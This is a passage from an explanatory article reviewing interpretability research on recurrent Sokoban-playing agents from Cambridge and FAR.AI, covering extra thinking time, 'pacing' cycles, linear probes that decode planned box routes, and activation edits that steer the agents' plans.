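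Both groups therefore find that the network can use extra thinking time long before it has finished learning, so this ability is unlikely to be a late addition to a fully learned reactive policy.

### Settling and second attempts

Another explanation is that the network needs to warm up. Its memory starts each level at zero, and its activations may take a few steps to reach the range in which the rest of the network works well. Thinking time would then help by letting the agent skip its worst early moves, even if it didn't use the time to plan.

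The two Cambridge networks with other shapes give this idea some support. Before its first move, the DRC(1,9) has updated its memory nine times, while the DRC(9,1) has updated each layer's memory only once. If settling took a few ticks, the DRC(1,9) should gain little from thinking steps, and it gained only 0.8%. But the DRC(1,9) is the weaker player, solving 84.9% of unseen unfiltered levels against the DRC(9,1)'s 94.2%, and it may be worse at using the extra time.

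Levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand give stronger evidence against a fixed warm-up. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. The entrance square is also a target, and a second box stands right beside it, next to the agent. Pushing this second box onto the entrance target earns +1 at once but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push it out of the way instead. They made 80 levels for each corridor length of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares.

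To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps for the four corridor lengths, from shortest to longest. The choice at the entrance is the same in all four versions, so a warm-up of fixed length would not produce this pattern. The agent seems to need the time to connect the far end of the corridor with the decision at the entrance. Each additional four squares took about one more step. The recurrent layers can carry a signal up to nine squares in a step, so the delay is longer than a signal needs to cross the corridor.

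In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking time and the vast majority with it. Bush and colleagues designed both sets to penalize a hasty first push, so these success rates don't indicate how often thinking time matters in ordinary levels.

Luck can't explain most of the gain from thinking steps. The steps might merely disturb the hidden state and give the agent a different attempt at the level, which would turn some failures into successes. But if the new attempts were no better than the old ones, the agent would on average lose as many levels as it gained, and FAR.AI's agent gained three times as many as it lost. Some of the changes may well still be due to luck.

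A cleaner control for both ideas would run the network for six steps on the board of a different level, then switch to the real level just before the first move. The memory would no longer start from zero and the agent's attempt would change, but the network would have no time to work on the real level.

### Long thinking times

Six steps are far too few for some levels. Taufeeque and colleagues gave their agent up to 128 thinking steps on the human-made levels, using the simpler readout that works on boards of any size. In most collections, two to four steps helped somewhat and more did not. In XSokoban, however, the agent solved one level only with 128 steps, or 384 ticks. The team tested 64 steps and then 128, so the level needed more than 64 but possibly fewer than 128. A warm-up from zero should have ended long before 64 steps. Still, one success among 40 levels is weak evidence that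 the network was making steady progress the whole time.

More thinking can also hurt performance. The agent solved another human-made level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. Unlike a search program that stores the best solution found so far, the network appears to have no safeguard against losing a working plan, and its state keeps changing after it has reached one. It may also be less reliable after so many thinking steps because an agent in training has little reason to leave the board unchanged for that long.

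Extra thinking time also doesn't remove every limit on route length. Taufeeque and colleagues built long but straightforward levels in which the agent has to push boxes through zigzag lanes from the left side to targets on the right. The agent solved these levels up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upward, regardless of thinking time. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the way.

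### What the extra computation might be doing

If the DRC searched like A\*, levels that require more work from A\* should also require more thinking steps from the DRC. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore. It repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining, and generates the positions that can follow it. Each such step is called expanding a node, so the number of expanded nodes measures how much searching a level takes. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated the remaining moves by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls.

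The number of nodes A\* examined was at most weakly related to the number of thinking steps the agent needed. Solution length was a better predictor. This fits a network that builds its routes piece by piece, and so takes more time on longer ones, better than a network that works through alternatives as A\* does. The result doesn't rule out search, because the number of nodes depends heavily on the estimate A\* uses. A search that took walls into account could skip many positions that this version of A\* has to examine, and different levels would be difficult for it.

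Computation also builds up over time when the agent isn't forced to wait. Anokhin and colleagues compared two recurrent Sokoban agents that perform almost equally well, one with two layers and one with four. They used a probe to read each agent's intended movements. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps of normal play. A network that computes less per step can apparently compensate by continuing the computation as it moves.

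The DRC thus does useful work on the current level after seeing the board, but we can't tell from the success rates what that work is. In the corridor levels, for example, the network might compare two plans and reject the one that seals the entrance. It might instead extend a single path backward from the far box until the path reaches the entrance and overrides the push. Both processes would take longer in a longer corridor and lead to the same first move.

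## Pacing: why the agent walks in circles early in a level

FAR.AI's agent sometimes starts a level by walking away from its starting square and coming back without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They detect it by looking for cycles, which are runs of moves that end with the player and all the boxes back on the squares where they began.

Pacing lowers the agent's reward, because each move carries a penalty of 0.1 and a detour delays every later reward. Two billion steps of training should discourage moves that only lose reward, so either training left a flaw in place or the agent gains something from the cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the cycles give the agent more time to compute. The network updates its memory at every step, whether or not the move is useful, and walking without pushing a box can't make the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues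 had already suggested that thinking time matters most in games where a wrong decision is irreversible.

### When cycles occur and what replaces them

Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 cycles on medium validation levels, after merging overlapping cycles. That would average about one cycle for every four of the set's 50,000 levels. Most cycles began within the first five steps, when the network has had little time to compute and all four boxes may still need a route.

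One test of whether the agent was using cycles to gain time was to give it thinking steps before its first move. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles in its first five moves. This fits the idea that the agent no longer needed the time, but it doesn't show what would have happened at any particular cycle, because the thinking steps can change everything the agent does afterwards.

In a second experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues examined cycles one at a time. Whenever the agent was about to start a cycle of N steps, they held the game still for N thinking steps instead, then compared the agent's next moves with those it had made after the real cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the two runs were identical for 30 steps or more, about the length of a typical solution on the unfiltered training levels.

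After the thinking steps, the agent skipped the circle it would otherwise have walked from this position and did what it would have done afterwards. The board and the player's position were the same in both cases, and only the network's memory differed. So in most levels, the same number of updates on a still board had the same effect as walking the circle. But this doesn't show what those updates achieved. The network might have been improving its plan, or an early tendency to wander might have worn off.

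In *Pacing Outside the Box*, an earlier account of the same research, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reported a third figure, that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" when the network had N steps to think before an N-step cycle. More precisely, the agent made no cycle during the N steps after the thinking steps in 82.4% of cases, compared with 98.8% after a real N-step cycle.

This test is more lenient than requiring identical play. After a two-step cycle, for example, it checks only the next two steps, so the agent could start another cycle on the third and still pass. It also differs from the 75% result, which concerns only early cycles and a fixed six steps of thinking at the start of the level.

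The thinking steps were an imperfect substitute. The agent started another cycle after them in about 18% of cases, compared with 1% after a real cycle. Part of this difference may come from the counting method, which merges overlapping real cycles into one and so makes it less likely that another cycle will follow soon after.

### The plan during a cycle

If the agent uses cycles to think, its plan should improve during them. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with a probe that reads the planned box pushes from the network's memory. They scored the decoded plan by how well it matched the pushes the agent later made.

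On medium levels, the plan's F1 score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.84 points per step outside them. The non-cycle steps came from the same stages of play, in levels where the agent was not cycling at that stage. This matching matters because cycles are concentrated early in a level, when any plan has more room to improve.

The plan therefore improves faster while the agent paces than at similar stages of other levels. This improvement must come from the network changing the plan rather than from boxes reaching their targets, because a cycle that touches no box leaves the remaining pushes unchanged.

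Plans may improve faster during cycles because they start out worse and so have more left to fix. If the network always removes the same share of a plan's remaining errors at each step, it would account for the difference if plans during cycles were about 1.7 times as far from a perfect score as other plans. The network would then be computing in much the same way during a cycle as at any other time.

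At 1.40 points per step, a six-step cycle would also raise the score by only 8.4 points. That may be enough if the agent needs only the next few pushes to be right, since it can keep planning as it plays.

### When waiting increases reward

A simplified calculation shows how much a delay must help before training would favour it. Ignore the rewards for individual boxes, and suppose that the agent either finishes the level at step T or fails and plays on until step 120. With a discount of γ = 0.97 and a cost of 0.1 per step, finishing at step T is worth

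$$S(T) = 10\,\gamma^{T} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

Finishing at step 30 is worth 2.01, and finishing at step 36 is worth 1.12. Failure is worth −3.25, which is the discounted cost of 120 steps. If the agent solves the level with probability p when it starts at once, and with probability q when it first waits six steps, waiting pays only if

$$1.12\,q - 3.25\,(1-q) > 2.01\,p - 3.25\,(1-p)$$

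This simplifies to q > 1.20p, so the chance of solving the level must rise by about a fifth, for example from 75% to 90%. The same calculation gives the following thresholds for other delays.

| Steps of delay | A 75% chance of solving must rise to | Delay can't pay if the chance is already above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 85% | 88% |
| 6 | 90% | 83% |
| 10 | more than 100% | 73% |

Most of the loss from a delay comes from discounting. On a level that the agent solves either way, a six-step delay lowers the return by 0.89, of which 0.67 is due to the later arrival of the +10 reward and only 0.22 to the step penalties. Even with the Cambridge group's penalty of 0.01 per step, the chance of success would have to rise by about a fifth to make up for the delay. The tenfold difference in penalties between the groups therefore matters much less here than its size suggests.

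On unfiltered levels, FAR.AI's agent fails too rarely for waiting at the start of every level to be worthwhile. Even on medium levels, six thinking steps raise the solve rate by only 4.7 points from about 77%, but it would have to reach about 92% to justify the delay. Pacing is worthwhile only if the agent does it mainly on levels where the extra time makes a large difference. The agent doesn't pace on every level. If the 13,702 cycles came from the full set of medium levels, at least 72% of those levels had none. But this count doesn't show whether the agent paces on the levels where time helps most.

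The calculation leaves out some effects. Including the rewards for boxes would probably raise the threshold, because a delay postpones those rewards too, and an agent that fails a level may still collect some of them. But a few steps of thinking can save wasted moves later, in which case the agent solves the level less than six steps late, or even sooner than it would have without the extra thinking. The delay is also shorter if the agent can think while it walks somewhere useful, so it has a reason to pace only when it can't yet safely make a useful move.

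Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyse this trade-off more generally. They give an agent "thought actions", which change its internal state but don't affect the environment or earn reward. They prove that an optimal policy never uses thought actions. Taking k of them before a good move multiplies the move's value by γ<sup>k</sup>, so the agent would do better to make the move at once.

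Training can still favour thinking before the policy is optimal. Hanna and Corrado show that a policy update selects a thought action only if it leads to a state whose value is higher by enough to offset one step of discounting. The agent should stop thinking when another step no longer raises the value by that much. Over six steps at γ = 0.97, the value must rise by a factor of 1/0.97<sup>6</sup>, or 1.20, which is almost exactly the threshold for Sokoban.

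In their illustration, an agent has to walk along a row of ten squares to a goal. Its policy moves it the wrong way in one thought state and the right way in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch thought states before walking. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal. After ten, it walks directly to the goal from anywhere, because it has learned the right move for each square and thinking is no longer useful.

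The theory doesn't transfer directly to Sokoban. Hanna and Corrado assume that no reward is negative, and in the version they analyse, the agent either thinks or acts at each step, whereas the DRC does both. But the theory suggests why pacing might survive long training. The ten-square agent can eventually store the right move for every situation. A network with 1.3 million parameters can't do this for every Sokoban level, so there may always be levels where more computation leads to a better move.

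Another of their experiments shows that ordinary moves can serve as thought actions. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that repeatedly named one of two opposite corners of a 5×5 grid and then walked to it. They then rewarded the network for visiting both corners in a set order, and it quickly learned to name each corner before walking there. When they blocked the naming actions, the network still began to learn the task, but much more slowly. A few moves towards a corner seemed to trigger its earlier habit of continuing to that corner. FAR.AI's agent, which cannot stand still, may similarly use moves for their effect on its memory.

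### Accidents, lost levels and indecision

The cycles might also be mistakes that training never removed, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that their ResNet, which plays worse but trained for just as long, almost never makes cycles. They infer that training was long enough to remove cycles that do serious harm, and probably those that do moderate harm.

This comparison is weaker than it seems, because cycles harm the ResNet's performance far more than the DRC's. Without a memory, the ResNet computes the same move probabilities whenever it returns to an earlier state, and is likely to get stuck. The DRC's memory has changed by the time it returns, so it can still solve the level and lose less than one point of discounted reward. Training could well have removed the ResNet's cycles and left some of the DRC's. The replacement experiment is better evidence that the DRC's cycles aren't accidental,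 though some of the early cycles that remain after six thinking steps may be.

Other cycles probably have nothing to do with planning. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it has to keep moving until time runs out. If it pushes no more boxes, it will eventually return to a square it has already visited, because the playing area has only 64 squares. Such cycles would mostly come later in a level, so they don't explain the peak in the first five steps. But they could explain part of the shortfall in the replacement experiment, since more thinking can't make the level solvable again and the agent would soon go back to circling.

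Indecision is harder to distinguish from thinking. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box beside its target and two equally short routes to the square from which the agent must push it. The agent takes three steps to the right while the route decoded from its memory grows towards the box. Just as this route is completed, the agent walks back to its starting square and takes the left-hand route instead. The detour wastes six steps, although the level needs almost no planning.

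When the researchers wrote one of the two routes into the network's memory at the first step, the agent followed that route without the detour. It therefore needed only something to settle the choice between the routes, not six more steps to find a way to the box. Thinking steps might also settle such a choice, so neither the replacement experiment nor the 75% drop in early cycles rules out indecision as the cause of some cycles.

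Indecision about where to walk doesn't easily explain why the plans for the boxes improve faster during cycles, since the box's route in the constructed level is obvious. A tie between two routes for a box could explain it. But in later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that in one level with two equally good routes for a box, the network chose one by the end of its second step. Such ties could therefore account for short cycles but probably not for long ones.

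Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe on the network's memory to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always predicts "yes". The 12.8% baseline implies that about 7% of the test steps were part of a cycle. The researchers conclude that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle.

That conclusion may be too strong for early pacing. The probe's training data left out the first five steps of each level because the plan is still forming then. Most cycles start in those steps, so the probe would have learned mainly from later cycles, which probably include more aimless walking in lost levels. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

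Without such a signal, researchers have to infer the purpose of pacing from its effects. The path-channel paper describes the agent as seeking extra computation when it needs it, but the network may have no separate mechanism for deciding to wait. It has to output a move at every step, and while its plan is incomplete, no push may stand out as the right one. If it has learned to avoid premature pushes, it will tend to walk around until the plan is clearer. It would then benefit from the extra time and pace most on levels where its plan was poor, just as it would if it were waiting deliberately.

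Researchers could test more directly whether pacing helps by blocking any move that returns the game to an earlier state and making the agent take its next most likely move instead. The agent should then solve about as many levels in fewer steps if the cycles are accidents, but push boxes too early and fail more often if it needs the extra time. Researchers could also retrain the network with an action for standing still that carries the same penalty as a move. An agent that paces to gain time should then replace some of its cycles with waiting, whereas navigation errors should persist.

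## Probes: reading the plan from the hidden state

The results on thinking time and pacing show that the agent's moves depend on how long its network has been computing, but many kinds of computation could have this effect. To find out what the network computes before the agent moves, the Cambridge group and FAR.AI both trained probes to predict the rest of the game from the network's hidden state.

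The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and what happens on a Sokoban square depends on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, with the part about each square in the 32 numbers at that position in memory.

### Two labels for each square

The box-direction label gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never" if it won't do so. The two groups define the agent-direction label differently. The Cambridge version gives the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, while FAR.AI's gives the direction in which it will next step off.

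Suppose the board is an open floor of three rows and five columns. The agent is in row 2, column 1, the box is in row 2, column 2, and the target is in row 1, column 4. The shortest solution is right, right, down, right, up. The first two moves push the box to column 4, the next two take the agent to the square below the box, and the last pushes the box up onto the target. At the start, the labels are as follows.

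| Square | Box direction | Agent steps on | Agent leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2, column 1 (agent) | never | never | right |
| Row 2, column 2 (box) | right | right | right |
| Row 2, column 3 | right | right | down |
| Row 2, column 4 | up | up | never |
| Row 3, column 3 | never | down | right |
| Row 3, column 4 | never | right | up |
| All others, including the target | never | never | never |

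The first two label columns agree wherever a box moves, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it. They would differ if the agent first crossed the square with no box on it. The labels also change during the game. After the first move, the box's starting square becomes "never" in both columns, since nothing more will happen there.

These labels record what the agent did, so researchers can fill them in only after the game has ended. A probe can therefore score perfectly on a level that the agent loses. The labels also leave out timing. On a level with four boxes, they give the routes but not which box the agent pushes first.

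### What the Cambridge probes found

The Cambridge probes use logistic regression. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of 32 weights $w_k$, which it multiplies by the cell-state values g at a square. The probability of answer k is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot g)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot g)}$$

and the probe predicts the most probable of the five answers. Bush and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, using the state after the last tick of every step in 3,000 games on unfiltered levels. They tested it on 1,000 games on other levels. A second version used the 3×3 patch of squares around the one in question. For comparison, they trained probes of both kinds on the raw observation instead of the cell state, to see how much a linear classifier could work out from the board alone.

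Averaging the F1 scores they list for the five answers gives these macro F1 values.

| Label | Probe input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction | 3×3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Agent direction | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction | 3×3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

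The probes on the cell state do much better than those on the raw observation, but the raw observation is a weak baseline because the contents of one square give almost no information about which way a box will leave it. A large network that saw the whole board could probably predict many of these moves, since the agent itself computes them from the board. The comparison shows that the agent's network has already computed the moves and that the probe only has to read them from the cell state.

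Giving the probe a 3×3 patch instead of a single square roughly doubles its scores on the raw observation but adds only 0.01 to 0.08 on the cell state. Bush and colleagues conclude from the small gain on the cell state that the network stores each piece of the plan at its own square. If it spread the information over neighbouring squares, a probe that saw only one of them would miss most of it.

This argument is strongest for box directions in layer 2, where the patch adds least. In layers 1 and 3, the patch closes about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so neighbouring squares hold some useful information there. That information could be about the next stretch of the same route, or the network could be storing it slightly out of place. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel in FAR.AI's network that marks each target one square away from its actual position.

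Bush and colleagues also tested probes that only had to predict whether the agent would visit a square, or push a box off it. These did just slightly better than probes that also had to predict the direction, so the network represents directions as well as the squares involved.

They also trained probes to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire cell state. These had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes but only modestly outperformed probes on the raw observation. So the network seems to store its plan as something closer to a map marked with directions than to an ordered list of moves, although it could hold such a list in a form that a linear probe can't read.

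### FAR.AI's probes on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes more information: all 192 numbers in the hidden and cell states of the three layers at a square. They trained and tested the probes on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each game. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions.

The two groups' probes differ in their scoring methods, inputs, levels and agent-direction labels. FAR.AI labels a square with the direction in which the agent leaves it, while Bush and colleagues use the direction in which it arrives. When Bush and colleagues tried the leaving direction, their single-square probes did moderately worse.

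Both groups found the boxes' routes easier to decode than the agent's. Most errors in the path decoded from the Cambridge agent are in the steps it takes between pushes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the boxes' routes first, then adds those steps where necessary.

FAR.AI's box-direction probe correctly predicted about 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe predicts the direction of the next push off a square, not when that push will happen, so its prediction can stay the same for 50 steps while the agent deals with other boxes. The 90% figure also leaves out pushes that the probe predicted but the agent never made.

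The order of the boxes was harder to read. A probe predicting which box the agent would push next had an F1 of 74.2%, and one predicting which target it would fill next had an F1 of 54.3%. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a complete plan needs this information as well as the routes.

### How the plan changes from tick to tick

If the network is working on its plan during thinking time, the probes' predictions should improve as it computes. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games and applied the single-square probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over the ticks for both labels in all three layers.

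FAR.AI's agent showed the same pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the length of its plan. They started at each box, followed the predicted directions from square to square, and added up the lengths of these chains. Both the total and the F1 score grew over the thinking steps.

A rising F1 score means that the decoded plan is getting closer to what the agent will later do. This would also happen if the network were gradually settling on a bad plan, so the score alone doesn't show that the plan is getting better. The higher solve rates after thinking time suggest that the plans do improve on average.

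The probes themselves may account for some of the rise. Bush and colleagues trained theirs only on states from the end of a step, and FAR.AI's probes had no training data from the first five steps. If the network encodes its plan a little differently early on, the probes will miss parts of it. Training a new probe for each tick would show how much this matters.

FAR.AI's measurements on hard levels support the idea that plans improve faster while the agent paces in cycles simply because those plans have more errors left to fix. The decoded plan had an F1 of 51.1% when the agent began a cycle, compared with 68.1% at the same stage of other games where it wasn't cycling. F1 then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points per step outside them. In both cases, the network removed about 2% of the remaining error per step.

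The low starting score still fits the idea that the agent paces when it needs time. An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues also fits this idea. They retrained the network with an action for standing still, at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1. With a smaller penalty, the agent stood still more often, but the total number of steps in cycles, including idle ones, stayed roughly constant because standing still had replaced some of the walking.

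### Pictures of a plan being built

Bush and colleagues applied a probe to every square and drew an arrow for each predicted push, which let them watch the plan develop. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets and often cover the whole solution very early in the game.

Some routes grow outward from a box, and others grow backward from a target. In one level, the arrows spread back from the lower-right target to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. In another, a route growing from a box meets and joins one that has already grown back from a target. Several routes can also grow during the same tick, which is natural for a convolutional network, whereas a standard search program extends one position at a time.

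Planned routes also change. In one level, the first decoded plan sends the upper-left box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. That push would block the corridor and keep the agent from reaching the far side of this box or another box beyond it. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In another level, the plan at first sends two boxes to the same target, the only one the upper box can reach. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower box's route switches to a different target.

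Bush and colleagues interpret such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans and rejects bad ones. The pictures show that the plan improves, but not why. They also can't show two routes competing for a square, because the probe outputs only one prediction per square. The network may have represented both plans throughout, with only their relative strength changing when one seems to replace the other.

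Pictures of the decoded path help explain the corridor levels from the thinking-time tests, where the agent has to avoid pushing a box into the entrance. At first, the path leads the agent straight into that box, which would seal the corridor. As the agent thinks, a second piece of path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. Once this piece reaches the entrance, the first step changes and the agent pushes the box aside. Longer corridors take more thinking time because the second piece has further to grow.

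These are all selected examples. Bush and colleagues show five for each pattern, on levels they built by hand to make the routes easy to see, and they took the plans from different layers. They don't report how often the agent builds or revises a route this way on ordinary levels.

### Missing players and moving walls

The same team also changed the levels in ways the agent had never seen in training. In some, they removed the player. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, which suggests that it works them out mainly from the positions of boxes, targets and walls, rather than by simulating what the player could do from its current square. In some of these levels, the plan later vanished completely, and Bush and colleagues can't explain why.

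In another test, a wall was added across a planned route after the first step. In all five examples, the network dropped the blocked route and found another, which it couldn't have done if its plan had been fixed by the opening position.

Removing a wall changed the plan less consistently. This opened a shorter route in each of five levels, but the plan switched to it in only three. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for alternatives. Training would have done little to correct this, because walls never move in ordinary Sokoban. A procedure that kept comparing all available routes should have found the shorter one each time.

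### Plans and thinking time early in training

The Cambridge agent began to benefit from thinking time at about the point in training when its plans became readable. To examine this link, the group trained new probes for each of the 50 copies saved over the first 50 million steps. They plotted the probes' macro F1 against the share of 1,000 medium levels that each copy solved only with thinking time.

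The two rose together, for both labels and in all three layers. Bush and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient.

This is what we would expect if the agent used the plans to benefit from thinking time. But many things improve during the first 50 million steps, so any two of them will tend to correlate. The F1 score might rise simply because a better player behaves more consistently, which makes its moves easier to predict.

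In a second, more specific comparison, the researchers measured how much each copy's F1 score rose between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking time. Copies with larger increases also tended to solve more additional levels. This connects the benefit to what happens during the thinking steps, although both quantities could still depend on the agent's general progress. A stronger test would compare agents that play equally well but differ in how much their plans improve.

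### Information that the network may not use

A channel that marks walls would help a probe predict that no box will leave those squares, even if the channel had nothing to do with the plan. In their later work on individual path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the earlier probes had put weight both on channels that carry the plan and on channels that merely correlate with it.

Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI had already seen signs that single channels might be enough. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 hidden-state values at each square. These small networks rewrite a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger collection, here 16 to 64 times the number of channels. Researchers use them when they suspect that a network packs several concepts into the same channels.

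For every interpretable feature, a single channel represented the same thing about as well or better. For the agent's next move, the channels' F1 scores were on average 5.9 points higher than the features'. For example, the channel for a move to the left scored 85.1%, and the matching feature scored 76.2%. For the positions of targets, the channel scored 97.8% and the feature 98.0%. Linear probes that used all the channels for the next move did about as well as the best single channel.

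These comparisons cover only the next move and the state of the targets, so they don't show how the network stores longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the interpretable features by eye and may have missed others. But the results suggest that researchers could study this network one channel at a time, without first decomposing its activations.

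## Interventions: changing the plan and watching the agent

A probe can read future pushes from the network's memory, but the network might hold this information for something other than choosing moves, such as helping the critic estimate the reward still to come. Each remaining step reduces that reward, so knowing the route would help the critic even if the policy never used it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a linear readout of the network's average activations explains 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates. They think the readout probably works by counting the squares the agent will step on.

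A network may hold information that it barely uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that editing language models' decoded beliefs, such as those about an opponent's hidden card, only weakly influenced the models' actions. Because a Sokoban agent might likewise barely use its plans, both Sokoban groups wrote different plans into their networks' memory and checked whether the agents followed them.

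### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To make the network represent an answer k, such as "up" or "never", at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for that answer, $w_k$, to the cell state g there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding $w_k$ to $g$ raises the probe's score for answer $k$ from $w_k \cdot g$ to $w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$. It also changes the score for each other answer $j$ by $w_j \cdot w_k$.

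The team built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. The team made 25 designs of each kind and rotated and reflected them to produce 200 levels.

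At every step, the researchers added the "never" weights to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction to one square, to start the agent or the box along the long route, and stopped adding these once it had set off. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and solved the level. As a control, they repeated the experiment with weights from randomly initialized probes, scaled to a similar size.

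| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probes | Agent route, random probes | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes. The trained probes did better at every layer, but some of the random ones also worked well. For agent routes in layer 3, the random probes' success rates averaged only 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have succeeded on over two-thirds of the levels. This may be because, when there are only two routes, disrupting the short one is enough to send the agent along the other. The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random edits almost never worked there.

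Bush and colleagues also show examples of the decoded plan four steps into a level. With the edit, the plan follows the long route, although the researchers wrote a direction on only one of its squares. The network seems to have treated the edited square as the start of a route and computed the rest.

The team then varied the strength of the edits by multiplying the weights by a constant. Weak edits changed too little, and very strong ones failed too, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range. Writing directions on more squares of the long route made weak edits more effective but strong edits less so.

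Leaving out the "never" weights lowered the success rate much more for agent routes than for box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the two kinds of route differently, and that agent routes depend more on which squares to avoid.

### Edits that help the agent solve a level

Steering the agent onto a worse route might still work partly by disrupting the agent. The team therefore also tried to improve its play on the 200 corridor levels. Without thinking time, the agent can't solve these levels because its first push blocks the entrance with a box.

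The researchers wrote into the cell state that the agent would step onto the entrance square, that it would push the box aside, or both. They repeated the edit at every tick until the agent moved the box. With these edits, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed, much as it does with extra thinking time.

The edit to the entrance square is especially informative because it doesn't directly change the planned push. The box is on the neighbouring square, and the network still has to connect the plan to walk through the entrance with the need to keep that square clear. The edit is therefore unlikely to be just triggering a particular move.

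The entrance edit worked very well in layer 2, where the box edit did no better than random edits. In layer 3, the box edit was much more successful than the entrance edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. But they infer this only from where the edits worked, and they have not identified the computation itself.

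### Single-square edits on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on ordinary hard levels instead of levels built for the purpose. They changed the activations h at a single square, using a probe with weights p:

$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

Here h · p is the probe's score for the desired direction, and α is the target score. If the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit adds enough of p to raise the score by 18. If the score is already above 30, this part of the edit does nothing. The edit also sets the scores for the other directions and for "no visit" or "no push" to zero.

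The Cambridge edit adds the same weights regardless of what the network already represents, while this one makes the smallest change that reaches the chosen score. Taufeeque and colleagues say they needed this more precise method to see effects on hard levels. They tuned α separately for each probe, because high values could make the agent act randomly and low values might not change its behaviour.

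| Information edited | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to push | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average is the share of 24,000 edits after which the agent acted as intended. An edit counts as a failure even when the agent has avoided a disastrous push by not following it. The researchers noticed that the agent often did not follow edits meant to make it push a box against a wall when the box would later have to be moved away from that wall.

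They introduced the best-case score to allow for this. In each of 8,000 situations, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious deadlock.

The best-case score is lenient because each edit gets three chances to succeed. At the average success rates of 49.3% and 7.1%, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 87% and 20% of the time, respectively. The best-case scores of 82.5% and 20.7% are close to these figures, so they don't show a stronger effect than the averages do. The averages are a better guide to how often a particular edit will work.

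Even so, changing the planned direction of a box redirected the agent about half the time, on levels not designed to make this easy. A probe can also predict the next box fairly well, but editing that information rarely changes which box the agent pushes, so even within the same network, decoding information well doesn't guarantee that editing it will change what the agent does.

### Why the groups disagree about agent directions

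The Cambridge group's edits changed the agent's walking route in at least 90% of cases, while FAR.AI's agent-direction edits worked only 7.1% of the time. This difference seems to depend more on the level than on the network. FAR.AI's network also responds to such edits in simple levels, such as the one with two equally short walking routes to a single box, but the edits had little effect in hard levels.

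In the simple level and the Agent-Shortcut levels, the plan for the boxes leaves the agent free to choose how to walk to them. During a push, the box plan determines the agent's moves, because the agent must step right to push a box right. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network follows its box plan when it has one and uses agent directions as secondary guidance.

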